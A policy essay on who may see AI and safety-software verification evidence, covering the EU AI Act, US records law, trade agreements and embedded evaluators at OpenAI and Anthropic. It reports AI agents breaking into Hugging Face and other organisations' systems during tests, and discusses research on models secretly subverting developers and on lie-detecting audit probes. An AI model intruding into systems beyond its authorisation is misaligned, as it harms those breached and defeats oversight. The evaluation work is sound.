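The law could require the manufacturer to show its code, proof and definitions to officials at a rail authority, and forbid them to pass the material on. The rail operator and the passengers would then learn whether the authority had approved the doors, and perhaps little else.

Giving access only to the regulator has several advantages. An outside expert needs the manufacturer's consent or a lawsuit to see the code, whereas an authority can demand the files and fine a company that refuses. Officials who leak secrets also risk more than a breach of contract. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secret without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. And fewer people see the code when a company shares it with only one authority.

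Files can leak even when only one authority holds them. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency announced that hackers had accessed documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine, and some of the documents appeared online a few weeks later. An authority that collects secrets from a whole industry is a more tempting target than a locked room at one company.

The power to demand files is also of little use to an authority that doesn't know what to ask for, as the FAA found with the 737 MAX. Expertise is scarce, and industry employs much of it. In an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers who could evaluate the most advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them. Experts in formal verification are similarly scarce.

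The hardest problem with giving access only to the regulator is that nobody else can check its judgement. If its staff failed to notice that a definition of "locked" doesn't account for a jammed lock, outsiders couldn't tell their approval from one based on a careful review.

### Source code under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of these arguments because it explicitly gives public authorities access to source code and shows how a legislature writes such a power today. It would not cover the door controller, which follows fixed rules that its programmers wrote and is almost certainly not an AI system in the legal sense.

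Article 74 concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, may see all the documentation and training data they need for their work. Source code is harder to get. According to the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 74*, an authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

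- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems
- it has exhausted tests and audits based on the developer's data and documentation, or those have proved insufficient.

This order of work would be awkward for a safety proof. The authority could read the specification and the list of assumptions early, since both are probably documentation. To replay a proof about the source code, it would need the code, and it would first have to show that everything else had fallen short. It could reasonably argue that tests always fall short of a proof. The Article does not mention proof scripts, so a developer might call them source code while an authority might call them documentation.

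The European Commission's *Article 92* covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. It allows the AI Office, a part of the Commission, to evaluate a model on either of two grounds after consulting a board of national representatives. The first is that the developer's answers to earlier requests for information were not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act. The second is that the Office is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission may then request access to the model, including its source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline and mention the fines for refusing. On the second ground, it does not have to try documents and tests first.

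The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure it runs on, up to the full access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did. Delaware's default standard gives court experts similar privacy.

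The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. In a small field this is more practical than the blanket exclusion in the Northern California model order. The developer may object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

Article 78 requires these experts, the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it. Margoni and King (2026) note that this confidentiality duty has limits, because Article 78 refers to the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive. One of those protects people who reveal wrongdoing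 to protect the public interest.

Deletion protects the developer, but it could also stop anyone from rechecking the authority's decision later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, partly addresses this by letting the AI Office order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, though only for AI systems the Office supervises directly. If the Office recorded a hash of the files it had read, it could delete its copy and still recognise the originals years later.

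### When the powers apply

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025. Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Articles 74 and 92 still apply from the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026.

That date matters less for Article 74 than it seems to, because an authority may see source code only to check the requirements for high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed those requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Until the relevant date, an authority has no requirements to check the code against, so it can hardly meet the first condition. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national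 authorities. A system already on sale by its date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

The same amendments strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it has Article 74's powers over documents and code, and can also inspect offices in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors.

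It must also publish its decisions on these systems, including their main content and any penalties. This appears to cover decisions to close a case because it found no breach. A company that loses has a strong reason to challenge the decision, but when the Office clears a company, outsiders may have only the published reasons to judge by. The rules for evaluating models under Article 92 do not require the results to be published.

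### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. One set of requests covered security, external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

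The requests followed disclosures that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during tests in July, and that Anthropic had found that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations. Commission officials said that both companies had told them privately before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This supports the case for a confidential channel, since a company may tell a regulator things it isn't ready to make public.

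By November the channel looked less reliable. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. A regulator that depends on confidential reports will miss whatever the company misses.

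The Act may not even cover the original incidents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on sale. According to a Commission official, it can still apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market.

None of the reported requests was for source code, so the strongest power in Article 92 appears untried. Virkkunen said that enforcement always begins with questions and that investigations could follow. The AI Office also seems to know it needs help. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited outside experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of the riskiest models.

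### What outsiders can get from the regulator

An outsider could ask the regulator for the files instead of asking the company. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else.

For decades, when companies were required to submit information, most courts applied this exemption only if disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. A trial judge ordered disclosure after finding that it would cause little competitive harm. The department accepted the ruling, but a grocers' trade association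 appealed.

The association won by six votes to three. The majority held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether information given without such an assurance is confidential. The other three justices would have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

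Suppose the door manufacturer gives a federal agency its list of assumptions in confidence. Under the old test, a passenger group could have argued that rivals gain almost nothing from knowing that the proof assumes a speed reading every 0.1 seconds. That argument is much weaker after *Argus Leader*, but it survives because Congress had amended the law in 2016 so that an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that this interest is the company's commercial or financial one. The agency would still have to explain how a rival could profit from knowing the 0.1-second interval.

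The exemption applies only to information from outside the government, so it doesn't by itself let an agency withhold its own reasoning. An agency can keep the manufacturer's files secret and still publish a full account of why it approved the doors, as long as the account doesn't reveal the secrets.

States have their own public-records laws, and companies can go to court to keep safety information from being released under them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, did this in California after applying to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles for a permit. When someone requested the application, the department let Waymo black out parts of it. The requester objected, and in January 2022 Waymo sued the department to stop it from releasing the full text. The disputed passages included how the company handles emergencies and what happens if a car heads somewhere it shouldn't. In February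 the judge sided with Waymo.

Waymo plausibly claimed that rivals could learn from its answers. But the answers covered subjects a passenger would care about, and the department had let Waymo choose what to black out. The court had to decide whether disclosure would hurt Waymo, so its ruling is not evidence that the department understood the answers or asked the right questions.

### Source code in trade agreements

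A trade agreement may prevent a government from letting outsiders see the code. The standard example is the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since July 2020. Under Article 19.16, none of the three countries may demand access to source code owned by a person from another member country, or to any algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

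The second paragraph makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to preserve the code and make it available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A footnote adds that disclosure to a regulator or court should not harm the code's status as a trade secret.

If an American company sold the door controller in Canada, the Canadian rail authority could demand the code after an accident. It could probably also demand it when examining that one controller for approval, though the wording is open to dispute. A Canadian law that made every foreign manufacturer publish its code before selling anything would almost certainly break the rule. A law that made them all open their code to private auditors might break it too. The exception names only regulators and courts,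 so an independent auditor is more likely to be covered when working for one of them. Article 74 of the AI Act would fit easily within such an exception because it requires a reasoned request about a single system.

The clause is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. It restricts governments, so a private railway can still write access to the code into a purchase contract. A public railway can do the same because the chapter does not apply to government procurement. The clause also covers only source code and algorithms, not every verification artefact. A specification describes what the software must achieve but not how, so a government could probably require companies to publish specifications and assumptions. The controller's invariant is a harder case because it reveals part of the method.

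The agreement also has general exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A government could rely on that exception, but would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. The CPTPP, an agreement among Pacific countries, has a narrower clause on source code that covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure.

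### Closed testing in the United States

American testing of AI models in 2026 shows what can happen when both the authority's criteria and the evidence are confidential. Hatheway reports that the federal body for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks. In May it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, an unusual role for an independent examiner.

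In June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary written that month by a former White House official, says the order set up a classified testing programme that was voluntary in name. The administration then withdrew public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, on security grounds, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to go only to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The commentator calls this a licensing system in practice and says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

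The commentator also doubts that the government has the expertise to write a good standard. He says senior officials dismissed a new head of CAISI, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of the appointment. He adds that much of CAISI's staff was reportedly under a stop-work order for part of the crisis.

His account is not neutral, because he has strong views on regulation and felt the need to say he was not speaking for OpenAI. But he considers the security fears legitimate and thinks the government was right to act. He predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard. Developers have released newer models since then, but the releases don't show what the government required or whether the models met those requirements.

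Governments have good reasons to classify some of this work. A published test for dangerous hacking skills could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But a government can keep the test questions secret and still announce which abilities it is worried about and what level it considers too dangerous. If it keeps those secret too, its approval is like a proof with a hidden specification, because even someone who trusts the examiner completely can't tell what the examiner has established.

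### Conditions for relying on the regulator

Regulator-only access can be enough for a decision the regulator makes, such as whether the train may carry passengers. The rail operator still needs the proof's assumptions to run the train safely, so the authority should publish them with the specification, or at least give both to every customer.

If the manufacturer objects, the authority could apply the test that Germany's Federal Supreme Court used in 2024 for trade secrets in competition investigations. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the test requires disclosure to be suitable, necessary and appropriate. Disclosing the 0.1-second assumption would let operators check their sensors, which they could not do with less information, and would do the manufacturer little harm. Disclosing the source code would probably fail the test, because the code would be useful to a rival but not to most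 operators.

The authority should publish its criteria before it examines anything and its reasons for each approval or refusal afterwards. American drug regulation shows that an agency can do this without revealing trade secrets. The Food and Drug Administration must publish its review file, without the company's confidential information, within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The file includes a summary of any disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them.

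Outside advisers can supply missing expertise and some of the missing scrutiny. They need to see the same files as the officials, under the same duty of secrecy, and the developer should not be able to veto their appointment. The EU's rules for evaluating AI models come close to this, but under them the experts have no right to tell the public whether they agreed with the Commission's conclusion. Advisers who can report only to the authority are a poor check on it, so they should be able to publish a short opinion that reveals no secrets.

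A court or a second team must also be able to repeat the audit after an accident or a change of government. The authority therefore needs to record the hashes of the files it examined and make the developer keep the originals. Being able to repeat the audit matters most where the authority has a reason to want a particular answer, for example because it promotes the industry or plans to use the product.

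For the doors, the public part could fit on two pages. It would give the specification, the four assumptions, the definition of "locked", and the program's version and hash. It would also list the checks the authority ran and any it left out, and include a paragraph from the outside advisers. The operator could use it to reject the slow sensor without reading the code.

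## What can outside evaluators of AI developers see and publish?

The EU's AI Office can demand an AI developer's files but has so far only asked questions. Private evaluators gained inside access to the companies first, under contracts they had to negotiate themselves.

Outside evaluators at AI developers mostly read test results, logs of what a model did, records of how the company trained it, and safety cases. Very little of this material is safety proofs. For example, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is to assess four claims at OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One is that training did not give the models an incentive for such subversion, and another is that the models have not attempted it during internal use. Neither claim is precise enough for a proof checker, so Apollo will have to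 weigh the evidence.

### AI systems with proved guarantees

Some researchers want developers to offer proofs instead. The best-known proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

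An auditor of such a system would face the same three questions as an auditor of the train doors, but the world model would be much harder to check. The door proof needs four assumptions about a sensor, some locks and a train, whereas a proof that a chatbot's medical advice is safe would need a model of what patients do with the advice. This kind of proof is more promising for a narrow task such as controlling a power grid, where engineers already have good models. It may also be easier to prove something about a plan or program that an AI system has written than about the system itself.

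As of 2026, AI agents have written proofs about Signal's encryption library, but those proofs don't cover the agents themselves. None of the outside assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the autumn involves a proof about how a frontier model (one of the most capable) behaves.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the reviewers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved in the break-in. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

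The review was supposed to take two days. According to Reuters, it took six, over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the reviewers had pointed out gaps in the data.

Even six days was too short for three people to read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents were much less reliable than human researchers and had much worse judgement. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The reviewers had nothing like a proof checker to catch mistakes in the agents' summaries.

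OpenAI redacted some of the report. The reviewers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, stood by their findings, and praised the access they eventually got.

They also admitted that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. No contract required this. An evaluator who depends on the developer for future invitations has a reason to be tactful even when completely free to publish.

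### The fight over publication

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies and to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access. Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". It also wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing, and companies to be able to protect sensitive information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles also gave developers time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but much less for a finding that the company ignored its own rules.

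Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It included independent evaluation but no instructions for carrying it out.

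In October Reuters reported that the private negotiations looked rather different from the public promises. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the companies were discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators, and whether to bar an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have become more flexible with some evaluators.

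Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

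The sources were anonymous, but Anthropic confirmed part of their account when it admitted that it could refuse to approve a new firm's report. Reuters had also seen a contract of a kind the companies already used with some evaluators. It could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which is a normal restriction in the technology industry. Its effect depends on what counts as confidential. Another person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that information about a model's risks can overlap with what a company considers crucial intellectual property.

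### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

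Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders who see the confidential evidence should therefore publish reasoned conclusions about it.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the terms). This right is useful because a reader who learns that METR considers a redaction unjustified knows to be suspicious, even without seeing the missing text.

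Only METR has these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest can make only narrow investigations and must get approval before publishing. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.

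### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Two METR reports from 5 November show how redaction can work. METR began the assessment behind them before it became an embedded evaluator, and the older terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Since October 2025, their benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

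In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

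Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions more serious than keeping a proof script secret would be. Competent evaluators who read METR's evidence might disagree, and nobody outside can tell how much, whereas auditors who replay the same valid proof in a sound checker will all get the same answer.

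Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his two reasons for them. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that METR was worried about. The second reason goes beyond competition, but Anthropic would want to hide the same facts from its rivals anyway, so an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more.

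METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had seen both the public version of Anthropic's report and a private version.

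METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* handled confidentiality differently. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, the company approved which non-public information could be disclosed, and METR then wrote one public report. This gives a company's managers the full findings, which may help them fix problems, but it also lets them decide which secrets become public.

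### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators will see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on what each assessment needs.

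Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI for four months. They can see relevant code and data, query unfinished versions of models, and examine training runs along with the recorded reasoning and rewards. However, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unflattering.

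Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with other employees who approach them, according to HeadTopics' repost of an NPR story, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. These terms will probably deter an employee who wants to report a problem quietly.

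Another rule covers what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of the report when no record supports it. In the New Jersey breath-test case, both code reviews missed an important feature that came out only when the programmer testified.

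*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says it was essential that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz quotes a further promise that OpenAI will not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

METR will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can choose what to investigate first within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment was narrower than METR had proposed in October. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of its trained models. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its work looks more like contract work than an audit.

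He welcomes the programme but says it does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same point to NPR, saying that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what it covers. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

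| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people for six days | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Seven agreed questions about one incident | Risks, incidents and company practices | Agreed claims about certain models and periods |
| Off limits | Queries to the main model involved | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
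| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | No veto; redactions only in narrow, predefined categories | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the published evidence |

### Time and money

Evaluators outside the embedded programmes often have less time than this. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Under the standard, evaluators should also disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest, which is how the lost day became public.

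Several evaluators have ties to the companies. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the evaluation, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that it gets free use of their models, shares a building with some of their staff, and has employees with close friends or relatives at the companies.

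Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths. Good relationships with manufacturers helped Adelard's assessors get source code. For an evaluator of AI models, they also have a drawback, because the developer can end the access at any time.

### Assurance levels

Readers of an evaluator's report need to know how much of it rests on what the developer chose to say. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation, including how it uses its models internally and makes decisions about safety.

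- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The researchers recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

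Under this outline, METR's new arrangement at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is harder to classify because it offers deep access to training records, but the evaluators depend on the company to choose the employees and confirm their statements. Neither arrangement comes close to ruling out deception.

Brundage and colleagues would protect secrets by showing some information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise anything too sensitive to share directly, though Greenblatt's experience with AI agents is a reason for caution about such summaries. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving the complete report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Every finding would state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer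 held, which would prevent an old proof from being relied on for updated software.

Many of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more business if companies adopted the proposal. But the contributors also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

### Can more data replace deeper access?

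A developer may refuse to show evaluators the inside of its model but let them ask it more questions. Goyal and colleagues tested when this is a fair trade. They built automatic auditors, each a small neural network called a probe, and gave them different amounts of three resources:

- access, from the model's answers alone to the values inside its hidden layers (the intermediate steps of its calculation)
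- data, meaning the number of queries or recorded replies
- computing power, measured by the size of the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times and looked for combinations that worked equally well.

The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other. An auditor who sees only the decisions for 50 people in each group will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, as much as the gap itself. With 5,000 people in each group, the typical error falls to about one point, and the auditor still needs no access to the model's internals.

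The experiment, on 1,650 small models, showed the same pattern. With the larger probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The second task was to catch a developer who cheats. When the auditor asks about one person, the developer returns the model's answer for a similar person who got the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing power. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. More data helped only when the probe had access to more than the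 answer.

For the third task, the probes tried to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 recorded replies but no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 replies and one hidden layer. With 3,000 replies and one layer they reached 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing. For one model, Mistral, however, more data could make up for the missing layers.

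Those scores came from the kind of lie the probes had trained on, in which the model had instructions to deceive. On other kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing, and more training data often made the results slightly worse. An auditor with excellent access could therefore trust a lie detector that fails on the kinds of lies the audit needs to catch.

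An evaluator who wants to measure discrimination could sensibly accept more queries in place of deeper access, but should not if they suspect the developer is tampering with the answers. The study is weaker evidence about the disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic, because two of its three tasks used tiny models with five inputs. It also did not test access to documents, logs or staff, which the evaluators were mostly arguing about. Goyal and colleagues say their method could cover documents and logs too.

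### What American law requires

A legal right to see the evidence would strengthen evaluators' position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies now have all the bargaining power, and that legislation should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The Act doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, and it gives outsiders no right to see developers' files.

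A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements go further than some evaluators' contracts, and an investigator can later compare the two versions. But the developer chooses what to redact, and no independent reader has to confirm that the redactions were necessary.

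The Act also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them narrowly. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger this duty, because the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. They also cite a California law of September 2026 on children's use of companion chatbots as a sign of growing support for compulsory audits and similar assessments.

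The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would impose audit requirements on frontier AI companies. These requirements might not help evaluators if they leave access and publication terms to the contract, because a developer could then comply by offering its current terms and choosing an evaluator who will accept them.

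## What should the access terms for verification artefacts say?

If a law requires an audit but doesn't set the access terms, the auditor gets only the access that the contract provides. The rail operator is in much the same position without any law, because it has to agree access terms with the door manufacturer before it buys. Courts, nuclear operators and AI companies already use most of the clauses such a contract would need, but no published contract appears to combine them for a safety proof.

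### What everyone may see

The public files should let customers work out what the developer has proved and whether their own product meets the proof's conditions. Customers need the specification, the definitions of its terms, the assumptions, the versions of the proof checker and compiler, and a list of what the proof leaves out. They also need the auditor's conclusions. seL4's developers already publish the technical items.

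The developer should also publish two fingerprints, one of the installed program and one of the secret files. An ordinary hash is best for the program, because the operator can hash the copy in a carriage and compare the results. An ordinary hash of the secret files could reveal their contents. If the only unknown in a settings file is a number between 1 and 1,000, a rival can hash all thousand versions and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the files before hashing them, much as a commitment does in a zero-knowledge proof. The auditor and the regulator would get the random number, so that either could later confirm that a file is the original.

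The maker of a hypervisor would object that publishing its definitions reveals much of the design, and for a large proof that objection is fair. The terms could let the developer publish a plain description in place of a sensitive definition, as long as the auditor has read the original and confirms that the description omits nothing a customer needs. Common Criteria already lets developers remove proprietary details from the public security target. The list of code the proof does not cover might also help attackers, so it should describe each part by its purpose ("start-up code") and leave out file names and line numbers.

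### What the auditor and the regulator see

The terms should let the auditor see everything behind the proof, including the logs of failed runs, and require the auditor to keep it confidential. Assessors and court experts already read source code on such terms, and a developer gains little by hiding the proof scripts from someone who has the code.

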